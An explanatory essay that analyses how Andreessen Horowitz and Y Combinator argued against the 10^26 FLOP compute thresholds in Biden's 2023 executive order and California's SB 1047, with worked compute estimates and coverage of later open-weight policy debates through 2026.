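# How Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator argued against compute thresholds for open AI models

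## The compute rules and the investors who opposed them

In 2023 and 2024, American officials and lawmakers began to regulate AI models according to how much computation went into training them. Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023, created reporting duties for models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. In February 2024, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a California bill that came to use the same threshold but imposed heavier duties. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, also known as a16z, campaigned against both, and the startup accelerator Y Combinator joined it in opposing the bill. They mainly argued that the rules would burden startups and put an end to powerful models that anyone can download. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, and President Donald Trump revoked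 the order in January 2025.

### What the thresholds count

A language model contains billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine its output for a given input. To train one, a developer runs text through it, measures how badly it predicts the text, slightly adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and repeats this a huge number of times. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one arithmetic step in that process, such as a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these operations, and a compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies.

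People often confuse training compute with hardware speed, partly because "FLOPS" can mean either. Speed is measured in FLOP per second, and it relates to training compute as miles per hour relate to miles. Biden's order used both, with 10^26 operations for a model and 10^20 operations per second for a computing cluster. A cluster of that size running at its theoretical maximum would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real training runs fall well short of the maximum, and at 40 percent of it the same job would take about a month.

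Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute from two figures that developers often publish, the number of parameters and the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) gives this as the common approximation, where the 6 covers a forward and a backward pass. For each token, the forward pass takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which accounts for 2 of the 6. The backward pass, which works out how each weight should change, takes about twice as many operations, which accounts for the other 4.

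Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which came out in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and took about 15.6 trillion tokens to train. So:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is 38 percent of 10^26, so Meta would have needed about 2.6 times as much compute to reach the threshold. In a letter to Wiener of August 2, 2024, a16z (2024) likewise placed the model above 3 × 10^25, citing data from the research group Epoch AI. This was the largest open model of mid-2024, so no open model was over the threshold during the fight over SB 1047. The investors strongly questioned how long that would stay true.

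"Open" here means that the developer publishes the model's weights. Anyone can then download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and modify it. The investors usually call this open source, although the training data and code often stay private. The most common modification is fine-tuning, further training of an existing model that usually takes far less compute than the original training. A company can fine-tune a general model to read medical records, and someone else can fine-tune the same model to remove its refusals to help with dangerous requests. The developer can't monitor either use or recall the copies.

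### What the order and the bill required

Biden's order regulated large models mostly by gathering information about them. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to make companies report on any "dual-use foundation model" they were training or intended to train (Federal Register, 2023). The term covers large general models that could pose serious risks to security or public health. Companies had to describe the training, who held the weights, how they protected the weights from theft, and the results of tests for dangerous abilities. Until the Secretary set better technical criteria, the rule applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters above the speed threshold had to report those too.

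Section 4.6 dealt separately with open weights. It ordered a public consultation and a report to the president, on the grounds that publishing weights could bring both substantial benefits to innovation and substantial security risks. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, opened the consultation in February 2024. In its request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the agency asked, among other questions, whether 10^26 was a useful cutoff at all, particularly for open models.

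SB 1047 went much further. Wiener amended it several times, and the investors attacked the version of June and July 2024 hardest. The July 3 text, quoted by the law firm Foley (2024), defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, where that compute also cost more than $100 million. Under the amended text included in the June analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), a developer who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations created a new covered model and took over responsibility for it. That is about four-fifths of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Models fine-tuned with less compute were "covered model derivatives", as were unmodified copies, and the original developer still had to account for the risks. From 2027 a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, could change the compute figures but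 not the $100 million.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, build in the ability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to set out tests and give "reasonable assurance" that neither the model nor its derivatives would pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill's examples of critical harm included mass casualties from a biological weapon and $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

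Before releasing a model, the developer had to assess its risks and put reasonable safeguards in place. Within 30 days after release, the developer had to certify under penalty of perjury that it had complied, and a senior officer had to sign a further certification every year. Outside audits would start in 2028. The shutdown duty applied only to derivatives the developer controlled, so it did not cover a copy on a stranger's computer.

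Neither rule banned open release. Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani noted in *What the executive order means for openness in AI* that Biden's order contained no licensing or liability provisions, and they judged it good news on balance for people who favor openness. The committee stated just as plainly that SB 1047 set up no licensing regime and did not ban models above a certain size. The bill did forbid releasing a covered model, open or closed, that carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A later a16z post, *The Precautionary Empire*, listed "banning open source" among the bill's obligations, but the bill's text contains no such ban.

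The main dispute was over whether the duties would prevent open release in practice. The worry had some basis, because a company that has released its weights can't watch for misuse and patch the safeguards as it could on its own servers. It must vouch in advance for what strangers will do with the model. Narayanan and his co-authors, who were not opposed to the order, wrote that "sufficiently serious liability would amount to a ban on releasing model weights". A critic whose statement appears in THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) conceded that SB 1047 did not target open source and that no open model had yet reached 10^26, but expected the shutdown requirement to hit open developers anyway. The bill's supporters answered, in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, that a developer could open-source any covered model after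 testing it and reasonably judging the risk. Whether that resolved the worry depended on what "reasonably" would mean for a model that nobody can recall.

### The investors

Marc Andreessen, who co-created the Mosaic web browser and co-founded Netscape, started a16z in 2009 with Ben Horowitz, who had run a software company. By August 2024 the firm reported over $35 billion in committed capital. Martin Casado, a computer scientist and former networking entrepreneur, is the general partner who leads its infrastructure investing. He publicly argued against SB 1047. In June 2024 the firm published an interview with Anjney Midha, then also a general partner, titled *SB 1047 What You Need to Know with Anjney Midha*. Midha called the bill "blatant regulatory capture" and said it would crush open-source AI research in the United States.

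Y Combinator funds very young companies in exchange for equity. Geek News Central's *Little Tech Brings a Big Flex to Sacramento* (2024) reproduces a June 2024 report that about half the companies Y Combinator supported were AI-related. According to the report, Y Combinator's first public move on the bill was a letter signed by more than 140 AI startup founders.

Wiener (2024) replied to both firms on July 1 in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. He accused them of misdescribing his bill and complained that neither had sent him a detailed proposal for improving it.

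### The Little Tech Agenda

Four days later a16z's founders published a political manifesto, *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024). It is the fullest statement of the worldview behind the campaign, though it isn't a reply to Wiener and doesn't mention his bill. It uses "Little Tech" for technology startups, as opposed to the big incumbents, and calls bad government policy the number one threat to these startups.

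Andreessen and Horowitz begin with a general argument about startups. They write that American technology, the economy and military power strengthen one another, and that startups lead in technology. But a startup's only real advantage is that it can start from scratch, while the incumbent has the brand, the customers, the money and influence over government. Startups that become dominant then press for rules that protect their position and that newcomers can't overcome, which economists call regulatory capture. Andreessen and Horowitz argue that this leads to monopolies and cartels, then stagnation, and they see half a century of weak productivity growth as a symptom.

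Andreessen Horowitz argued that startups need their own political voice because big companies are represented in Washington and startups, as an industry, are not, so policy drifts against startups even when nobody intends it. The firm therefore promised to support politicians who support Little Tech and oppose those who oppose it, regardless of their party or their views on other issues.

This is a reasonable account of how regulation can go wrong, and a large economic literature supports it. But Andreessen and Horowitz offer little evidence themselves. They don't work through a single case in which an incumbent used a rule to kill a startup, and weak productivity growth has many other possible explanations.

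The capture argument also fits compute thresholds awkwardly. Regulation favors incumbents when compliance costs are roughly fixed, because a large company can easily absorb a cost that could bankrupt a company of ten people. a16z made this point about SB 1047's certifications. A high threshold is supposed to prevent this by exempting small companies. The capture argument therefore works only if startups end up above the threshold or depend on open models whose developers are above it, and a16z argued both.

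The incumbents also did not behave as the theory predicts. The committee's list of opponents includes TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, trade groups with the largest technology companies among their backers, and a16z told Wiener that "nearly every major developer and investor in the AI ecosystem" had concerns. Most of the big laboratories showed little sign of wanting SB 1047 as a barrier to competitors. This counts against the idea that large companies were behind the bill, but it doesn't refute the whole argument, since a large company can dislike a rule and still gain an advantage over smaller rivals from it.

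The agenda mentions AI only three times. One mention is a complaint that regulators are getting permission to treat AI as harshly as they treated blockchain companies, and the other two are hopeful lines about AI in manufacturing and defense. The agenda does not mention open source, open weights or compute.

In November 2024, Andreessen Horowitz issued a joint statement with Microsoft, *AI for Startups*. In it, Horowitz, Smith and colleagues (2024) asked for a regulatory framework that protects open source, rules aimed at the misuse of AI, and regulation only where its benefits outweigh its costs. They also wrote that Little Tech and Big Tech can work together on policy, which seems at odds with the firm's manifesto about incumbents who want to kill startups early.

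### The conflict-of-interest objection

An obvious objection is that these arguments serve the venture capital firm's own interests. Dave Karpf, who studies digital politics at George Washington University, raised it within a week in *The "Little Tech Agenda" is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* (2024). He describes a16z as an investment portfolio whose partners spend money on politics to protect it. They own stakes in AI startups, so they want a hands-off approach to AI. He put the firm's spending on political action committees at nearly $50 million, most of it through a cryptocurrency group.

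His best point is that Andreessen and Horowitz, in their own agenda, object to regulators stopping big companies from buying startups. That objection would be strange if their aim were to keep incumbents from buying up their challengers, but it makes sense for investors, who get paid when a startup is sold.

a16z has never hidden the holdings. In the August letter a16z told Wiener that its funds held investments in nearly 100 AI development firms, open-source developers among them. But it offered the figure as a credential: working closely with so many founders gave the firm "keen insight" into the technology. It also rejected Wiener's description of its partners as fearmongers and said that its concerns were substantive ones about startups and small businesses. That is a fair answer as far as it goes, though knowing a business well and profiting from it are perfectly compatible, and here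 both were true.

Still, the investors' financial interest doesn't determine whether their arguments are sound. Whether SB 1047 required a kill switch in downloaded models depends on the bill's text, and 6 × parameters × tokens gives the same result no matter who calculates it. People with no fund to protect shared some of the firm's worries. Narayanan and his co-authors, for example, warned about liability. The capture argument also depends on interest, since it treats who stands to gain from a rule as a reason to distrust it. Anyone who dismisses a16z's arguments because of its portfolio should be ready to accept the same reasoning when Midha applies it to the large AI companies.

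Andreessen Horowitz's financial stake matters when it makes claims that outsiders can't easily check, such as what young AI companies typically spend on training, or its prediction that founders will leave California. Those claims rest partly on trust in the firm, so they need support from someone else's figures.

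## The campaign against the 2023 executive order, and its sequel in Washington

Andreessen submitted a written statement to the Senate dated October 24, 2023, six days before Biden signed the order. He was a guest of the AI Insight Forums, a series of meetings on AI that a bipartisan group of senators held that fall. He asked lawmakers to leave open-source development unregulated and to punish people who misuse the technology. *The Stifling Potential of Biden's Executive Order on AI* (Le, 2024) quotes his warning that the future of AI "shouldn't be dictated by a few large corporations".

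On November 3, four days after the signing, Casado publicized an open letter to Biden. The Press Herald reported that a16z had sent it and that its signatories included Amjad Masad of the coding startup Replit, Arthur Mensch of the French AI developer Mistral and Tobi Lütke of Shopify. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the programmer John Carmack also signed. In *Open Source AI*, McNamara (2023), an engineer who signed too, summarized the letter as arguing that the order's broad definitions threatened open-source AI, that open-source AI was more transparent than closed AI, and that America stood to lose money and military strength. Le attributes a more precise complaint to the letter, that the term "dual-use foundation model" was vague enough to impose reporting duties on small companies.

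Casado made the argument at greater length in his own statement to the Senate forum on December 6. Horowitz took it to lawmakers and White House officials in early 2024, and in March a16z filed a comment with NTIA, which was running a consultation on open weights. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC*, a16z told NTIA to be wary of general claims that open models are riskier than closed ones, especially from AI companies that want to escape competition. Y Combinator also filed a milder comment praising open models.

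Opponents of restrictions make much the same argument throughout. They say open AI ends up more secure because anyone can examine it, so people find its flaws sooner. They also say that restricting it would leave the technology to a few big companies and help China catch up, and that it is unnecessary because the law can punish whoever does the harm.

### Source code and weights

Casado (2023), in *The Greatest Technological Risks in the AI Era*, compared open source to peer review, with thousands or even millions of people checking each line for flaws. He concluded that open systems are "inherently secure". Open-source software has a good security record, and much of the internet runs on it. But the comparison holds only if a model's weights are like source code, and they differ in the most important respect.

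Suppose a program lets anyone log in with an empty password. A reviewer can find the faulty line in the source code, correct it and publish the fix. But if Llama 3.1 405B gives dangerous chemistry advice, no single weight is responsible, so people have to run the model on many inputs or do difficult research on its internals to find the flaw.

Repairs also work differently for open models than for servers. The owner of a vulnerable server wants the fix and installs it, but someone who wants dangerous advice from a model will keep the old copy or fine-tune the new one until it stops refusing. In its July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, NTIA noted that people can get around the safeguards of closed models too, but found that the countermeasures available to a closed model's provider don't work reliably once the weights are public.

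Still, access to weights is valuable for security research. NTIA credited open models with letting academics and nonprofits study vulnerabilities, watermarking failures and models' inner workings, which they could hardly do through a company's chat window. Hospitals and banks can run an open model without sending confidential data to anyone. Casado's point about universities is also strong, since few academics could afford to train a large model. These arguments support keeping weights available to researchers, but they don't establish that a model becomes safe because many people have downloaded it.

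### The claim that the black box was solved

Casado answered in one sentence the objection that AI models are black boxes, meaning that nobody can explain how they arrive at their outputs. He wrote that "recent advances by the AI industry have now solved this problem". The same claim appears in Andreessen's Senate statement, the letter to Biden, and written evidence that a16z gave the UK Parliament.

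The claim was false, and Casado cited nothing to support it. It mattered because the comparison with source code depends on people being able to understand what they inspect. Critics accused the firm of misleading governments. Carmack later said he hadn't proofread the letter he signed, and both he and Casado acknowledged that the claim was wrong. Casado's statement on the Senate's website carries no correction.

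Interpretability, the field that works on this problem, has made real progress since. Researchers can identify patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to particular concepts, and trace some of the steps behind some answers. But in a 2025 essay Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", though he thought recent breakthroughs had put the field on the right track. In July 2026 his company was still proposing to test powerful models for dangerous abilities and alignment problems before release. Developers would need such tests much less if they could find these abilities and problems by examining a model's weights.

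### Who would have had to report

The charge of regulatory capture was better supported in 2023 than in the later fight over SB 1047. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had supported licensing. The Press Herald reported that Microsoft, asked for comment, pointed to congressional testimony in which its president, Brad Smith, supported licensing by an independent body. Jai Ramaswamy, a16z's chief legal officer, complained in The Information that the incumbents had used the Senate forums to push for licenses that would largely cut out competitors. Licensing would have been a serious barrier for small developers, and it was reasonable to fight it.

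Biden's order did not require licenses, however. In an interview with Axios in February 2024, Horowitz called parts of it "stunningly obviously regulatory capture", including its approach to open source, which at that point consisted of a consultation and a report. He also blamed his own side for not having been in the conversation enough in the first round. That explanation differs from regulatory capture and is closer to the later manifesto's point that startups lacked a voice in Washington.

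Casado told the Press Herald that reporting to the government would probably make AI harder and more expensive to develop, and Le argued that startups, which rarely have compliance staff, would suffer most. Neither explained how a startup would come to owe a report. The letter's complaint about the definition was fair in one respect. "Dual-use foundation model" could cover models with only tens of billions of parameters, and NTIA applied the term to Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from Mistral, whose chief executive had signed the letter. But the reporting duty began at 10^26 operations. Mixtral has about 47 billion parameters, so by the formula for training compute Mistral would have needed

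10^26 ÷ (6 × 4.7 × 10^10) ≈ 3.5 × 10^14 tokens

to reach the threshold. That is about 350 trillion tokens, some 23 times what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. The true figure would be higher still, because Mixtral uses only some of its parameters for each token.

So Mistral could make a model that fit the definition and come nowhere near the threshold for reporting it. The remaining worry was that the Secretary of Commerce could replace the 10^26 figure with a stricter one. This was a good reason to ask for a firm lower limit, but it was a weaker complaint than that the order burdened startups.

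### Whether anyone could enforce the threshold

Horowitz had a separate objection, that a rule based on FLOP was too difficult to enforce. It matters who would find it difficult. A developer chooses the size of its model and the amount of training text, so it can work out its own total before the run starts. It can then check the result against its hardware. Take 10,000 chips that each average 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

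10^4 × (4 × 10^14) × (8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP

This is about a third of the threshold. Companies track these quantities anyway because computing time is one of their largest costs.

Some cases near the line are awkward. A developer might use a second model to write training text, or abandon a run and restart it from a saved copy, and a rule has to specify whether those operations count. These choices could change a total by some percentage, but they would rarely leave a company unsure whether it had used 10^24 or 10^26 operations.

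Catching a developer that lies is harder. The government can't see inside a private data center, and nobody can determine training compute directly from a finished model. Officials would have to rely on cloud bills, chip purchases, whistleblowers and the order's separate reporting duty for large clusters. If Horowitz meant this, he had a point, though lies are also hard to catch under many other rules that depend on companies' own records. His firm also relied on outside estimates when they helped its case, citing Epoch AI's figure for Llama 3.1 in its letter to Wiener six months later.

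According to Axios, he instead wanted a digital key, checked by thousands of validators, to authenticate content so that people wouldn't have to trust one company or administration. That might help someone find out where a video came from, but the Commerce Department couldn't use it to find out how much compute went into a model.

### China, and punishment after the fact

Casado told the Senate that if American AI lost momentum, the country would lose military strength and influence over the world's technology. He expected "overbearing regulations" to let China reshape the internet along more authoritarian lines. His argument is incomplete for open-weight models, because the Chinese military can download them too. Casado could reply that a lively American industry is worth more than keeping any single model secret. That may be right, but the case against a given rule would then depend on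 how much it slowed the industry, and a reporting requirement would hardly have stopped a company from training models.

By 2026 the firm could point to the spread of Chinese open models. In *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, a16z's essay of April 28, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) wrote that 80 percent of developers who build with open-source tools use Chinese ones, and that the Qwen models of the Chinese company Alibaba had passed 700 million downloads. They also cited a study by a16z and OpenRouter that put Chinese open models at up to 30 percent of "all AI usage" in some weeks of 2025. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests on to many different models, can count only its own traffic, so the figure doesn't cover all AI usage. Still, China does lead in open models.

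Ramaswamy and Perault blame American policy for part of this. They think the early talk of restrictions "likely cast a shadow" and led some developers to keep their models closed, but they name no developer who did so. No federal ban on open weights took effect in these years, and the Chinese surge they describe came mostly after Biden's order had been revoked and the California bill had failed. Investment decisions take time to affect products, so a scare in 2023 could have had effects in 2025. A simpler explanation is that the leading American laboratories earned their money by selling access to closed models, while Chinese companies that wanted users abroad gave theirs away.

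The last step, punishing misuse and leaving development alone, works well for a large class of harms. If a company builds a lending service on an open model and the service discriminates, the company is easy to find and can pay damages. Ramaswamy and Perault rightly point out that different firms may train the model, run it and sell the product. Usually the seller knows the most about the customer and should bear most of the blame.

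Punishing misuse works badly where nobody can find the culprit, or where the harm, such as an epidemic, is too large for any court to put right. It also doesn't rule out gathering information beforehand, which was most of what Biden's order did. The 2026 essay even accepts that where lawmakers require disclosure, the duty should typically fall on the developers who do the original large-scale training, since they have the information. The order required reports from those same companies.

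### What NTIA decided

NTIA published its report in July 2024, after receiving 332 comments. It organized the report around marginal risk, the risk that releasing weights adds beyond what closed models and existing tools already pose. A model that explains how to grow a common bacterium adds no marginal risk if people can get equally good instructions from a search engine or a closed chatbot. NTIA also compared new open models with those already in circulation, which no rule could withdraw. Researchers from Stanford and Princeton had recommended this approach in their comment, and a16z's request not to single out open models was consistent with it.

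NTIA found that no model of the time, open or closed, gave more help with biological or other weapons of mass destruction than material already on the internet. It was less sure about cyberattacks. It concluded that the evidence was insufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they would never be appropriate. It advised the government to leave open weights unrestricted for the time being, collect evidence and compare it with thresholds set in advance, and be ready to restrict access if the risks grew.

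This was a win for the investors. Ramaswamy and Perault later described the report as having rebutted and questioned claims about the dangers of open models. It did recommend no restrictions, but their summary omits how conditional that advice was. NTIA wanted the government to compel audits and disclosures where appropriate, for closed models as well as open ones. It also identified a problem with waiting for evidence: researchers mostly study models that are already out, so proof that a model is too dangerous to release may arrive only after its release. NTIA suggested watching the best closed models for early warning, since open ones were likely to match them within months or years.

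In the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department left open weights out of a new export rule on the grounds that their benefits currently outweighed the risks. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. This ended the reporting duty, and the government lost a source of the kind of information that NTIA had wanted it to collect. In July 2025 the new administration's AI Action Plan included a section on encouraging open models, and for the moment a16z had nearly everything it had asked for in Washington.

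### The return of government review

In June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Mark Warner, describes the order as setting up a voluntary review of frontier models before release. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* noted that Trump's officials had once mocked the idea.

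The order's critics include supporters of small companies. The White House did not publish the review framework, and Techdirt asked how a16z could square its support for Trump with a system that was "significantly worse" for Little Tech than Biden's. The question is fair, because a startup in 2023 could look up the 10^26 threshold and see that it had nothing to report, while a startup in 2026 couldn't read the rules. But the new review was voluntary, and according to Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work*, it exempted open-weight models from testing, though Transformer thought they arguably posed the greatest risks.

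Officials were meanwhile considering limits on Chinese open models. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Axios, reported that the Commerce Department had looked in 2025 at blocking access to them. On July 14, 2026, a senior official did not rule out further executive action, according to Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026). Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that approached the performance of the best American ones, came out after that, as did reports that parts of the administration wanted to restrict such models.

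The industry answered on July 24 with an open letter, published as Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator were among its 25 original signatories. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) counted 235 by August 2, including Amazon and OpenAI, and credited Microsoft with organizing the effort. Microsoft had supported licensing in 2023, and OpenAI was one of the companies that a16z had suspected of wanting to shut out open competitors. The capture theory didn't predict that the three would sign the same letter. Microsoft's and OpenAI's interests may have changed. Microsoft rents out computers on which customers run open models, and OpenAI had by then released open weights of its own.

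The signatories repeat much of the 2023 case, arguing that open weights let startups build on advanced models cheaply, keep customers from depending on one supplier, and give many more people the chance to find vulnerabilities. Casado had called open systems inherently secure, but a16z now signed a statement that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. The signatories ask lawmakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to tie protections to demonstrated harms. They don't mention compute thresholds, because the threat they had in mind was a ban on particular models, which an argument about FLOP would not have addressed.

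### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic was the most prominent company that did not sign. Some people accused it of wanting a ban to protect its closed models, and Amodei published a reply on July 27. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated such a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He also argued that barring American companies from using Chinese models would do little for security, since legitimate businesses do not plan attacks. He proposed stricter controls on chips for China, action against industrial-scale distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), and mandatory safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

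The signatories and Amodei disagree mainly about whether defenders can keep up with attackers when both have advanced AI. The signatories argue that if attackers have it, defenders need comparable models, and their example is cybersecurity. The argument is plausible there, because a defender who finds a hole can often close it within days. Amodei's example is biology. He fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while vaccines and treatments take years to develop and distribute even when everything goes well. Giving both sides the same model would not make them equal. The letter's most serious omission is that it doesn't discuss biology. Amodei doesn't show that such a model exists, and he argues that testing should settle the matter.

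Anthropic has its own commercial interest in this debate, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya stressed. The firm found the complaint about distillation hard to understand from an industry that has been sued for training on allegedly pirated books. It also said that the worry about China is about which state has the capability, not about safety. That seems right for the chip controls but not for testing, which would also apply to Anthropic's models.

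Mandatory testing would also bring back the problem that the 10^26 figure was meant to solve, which is deciding which models to cover before anyone has tested them. Amodei supports exempting less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, but he gives no cutoff. He also doesn't specify what should happen to an open model that fails. If its developer could not release it, the rule would be much closer to a license than anything in Biden's order.

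## Andreessen Horowitz's case against the 10^26 threshold in SB 1047

SB 1047 also had to single out models before anyone had tested them, and it did so mainly by compute. Andreessen Horowitz criticized this twice in 2024. On June 19, Midha (2024) said in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* that tying regulation to a fixed amount of compute was "completely flawed." On August 2, Ramaswamy sent Wiener a 14-page letter (Pirate Wires, 2024). Its detailed objections began with the threshold.

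Midha and Ramaswamy argued that compute is a poor measure of danger and that any fixed threshold soon goes out of date. They also said that nobody had defined training cost, that the bill would soon cover startups, and that a state office could change the threshold at will. They wanted the law to target people who misuse models rather than the models themselves.

### Compute as a measure of danger

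Midha compared training compute to the steel in a car. The amount of steel helps distinguish a sedan from a truck, but it doesn't tell you much about what the vehicle can do. The comparison is fair, since a developer with better data or methods gets a more capable model from the same compute. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, is a later example. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI trained it on more data than any other model to that date, yet evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

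But governments do regulate vehicles by weight. American drivers need a commercial license for trucks above 26,000 pounds, even though a drunk driver in a sedan is more dangerous than a sober one in a truck. Weight is easy to measure and is related to the damage a crash causes. Compute is similar. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) treats it as a useful proxy for capability because models trained with more compute tend to score higher on benchmarks. SB 1047 also needed a measure that developers know in advance, because some of its duties began before training.

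In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener told Y Combinator, which had raised the same objection, that he could understand the concern. He used 10^26 to exclude models, because every public model of the time was below it and tests suggested that none could cause critical harm. He didn't claim that every model above it was dangerous, and he added that the state could change the figure from 2027. The test results were a good reason to leave out the models of 2024, but they don't show that a model built two years later with the same compute would be equally harmless.

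Researchers also disagreed about compute thresholds. Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab Cohere For AI, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes too quickly for fixed thresholds to work. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), defended thresholds as a first filter. They would use compute to decide which models deserve a closer look, but not what precautions a model needs.

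Neither side thinks compute measures risk directly, so their positions are closer than they sound. SB 1047 partly used compute as a filter, because whether a developer could release a covered model depended on the model's assessed risk. But the bill went beyond filtering by also requiring security measures, a shutdown capability and audits for every covered model.

### Bigger budgets and better methods

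In his argument about obsolescence, Midha correctly said that as algorithms improve and computing gets cheaper, models trained with far less than 10^26 operations will match the 10^26 models of 2024. But his conclusion that the threshold "would quickly expand to cover many more models" doesn't follow. If developers need less compute for a given ability, fewer models with that ability reach the threshold. The threshold would cover more models if developers used more compute to train them.

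Andreessen Horowitz (2024) gave a figure for that growth in the August letter, citing Epoch AI: the compute used to train AI models was rising 4.1-fold a year. Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. If its successors kept to that rate, they would pass the threshold after *t* years, where:

3.8 × 10^25 × 4.1^t = 10^26

t = ln(2.63) ÷ ln(4.1) ≈ 0.69 years, or about eight months

Now suppose that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third every year. The rate is only illustrative. After two years, the ability of a 2024 model at 10^26 would take

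10^26 ÷ 3^2 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 operations

That is about a ninth of the threshold, so the new model would escape the rule.

| Years after mid-2024 | Successor to Llama 3.1 405B, growing 4.1-fold a year | Compute needed to match a 2024 model at 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 6.4 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^25 |

A fixed threshold covers more and more of the largest models but misses smaller ones that can do what the largest could two years earlier.

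The second effect appeared within months, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. This open-weight model beat Llama 3.1 405B on many benchmarks. DeepSeek's technical report gives 37 billion active parameters per token and 14.8 trillion training tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is less than a tenth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B and about a thirtieth of the threshold.

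Other opponents of the bill had anticipated this. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* objected that one company could train a model above the threshold and face regulation "in perpetuity", while a competitor could match it more cheaply six months later and face none. "In perpetuity" was an exaggeration, because the yearly certifications lasted only while the model was in use or available. The rest was right, but it is in tension with a16z's warning that the rule would soon cover startups, since an efficient startup would be the competitor that escapes regulation.

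An earlier draft of SB 1047 also covered any model that its developer expected to be about as capable as a 10^26 model of 2024. Wiener replaced this with a requirement that a model use more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, a change that Zvi Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, described as severely weakening the bill. The old clause would have kept covering equally capable models as training came to need less compute, but a small company would have had to predict its model's abilities before training it, whereas it can look up its compute. Wiener gave up some coverage for that certainty, which helped startups most.

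### What counts as $100 million

Midha said the new cost condition had the same flaws because nobody had defined what training cost includes. He asked whether developers should count data purchases, researchers' salaries, earlier training runs, human feedback, and the cost of a base model trained by someone else.

Most of the answers were already in the bill. The July 3 text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) counted only the cost of computing power, based on the developer's reasonable assessment of average cloud prices when training began, so salaries and data purchases didn't count. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had described the condition in nearly the same words for its hearing the day before Midha's post appeared. His question about earlier runs was a good one, because the bill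 didn't specify whether an abandoned run added to the total.

Whether a model trained with just over 10^26 operations was a covered model also depended on the price of computing. A chip that averages 4 × 10^14 operations per second does 1.44 × 10^18 in an hour, so 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours. That costs $208 million at $3 per chip-hour and $139 million at $2. At $1.44 the cost drops to $100 million, and below that price the model would no longer be covered.

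Under SB 1047, a company that trained its own model from scratch would be covered only if it used more than $100 million worth of compute on that one model, and that figure would rise with inflation. Better chips make computing cheaper, so a training run of a given size would become less likely to meet the cost threshold over time. This undercuts one of the strongest claims in Andreessen Horowitz's August letter to Wiener, which said that, given Moore's law (the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years), it was "a virtual certainty" that the thresholds would soon cover many startups.

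### The evidence in the August letter

To show how quickly thresholds age, Andreessen Horowitz pointed to the export controls of the 1990s, which restricted sales of "supercomputers" and would apply to today's phones. The firm noted that an iPhone 14 can perform 15.8 trillion operations per second. But those controls measured hardware speed, while 10^26 is a total. At the iPhone's speed, the total would take

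10^26 ÷ (1.58 × 10^13) ≈ 6.3 × 10^12 seconds

or about 200,000 years. SB 1047 did have a speed figure, 10^20 operations per second for computing clusters, and it would take more than six million iPhones to reach it.

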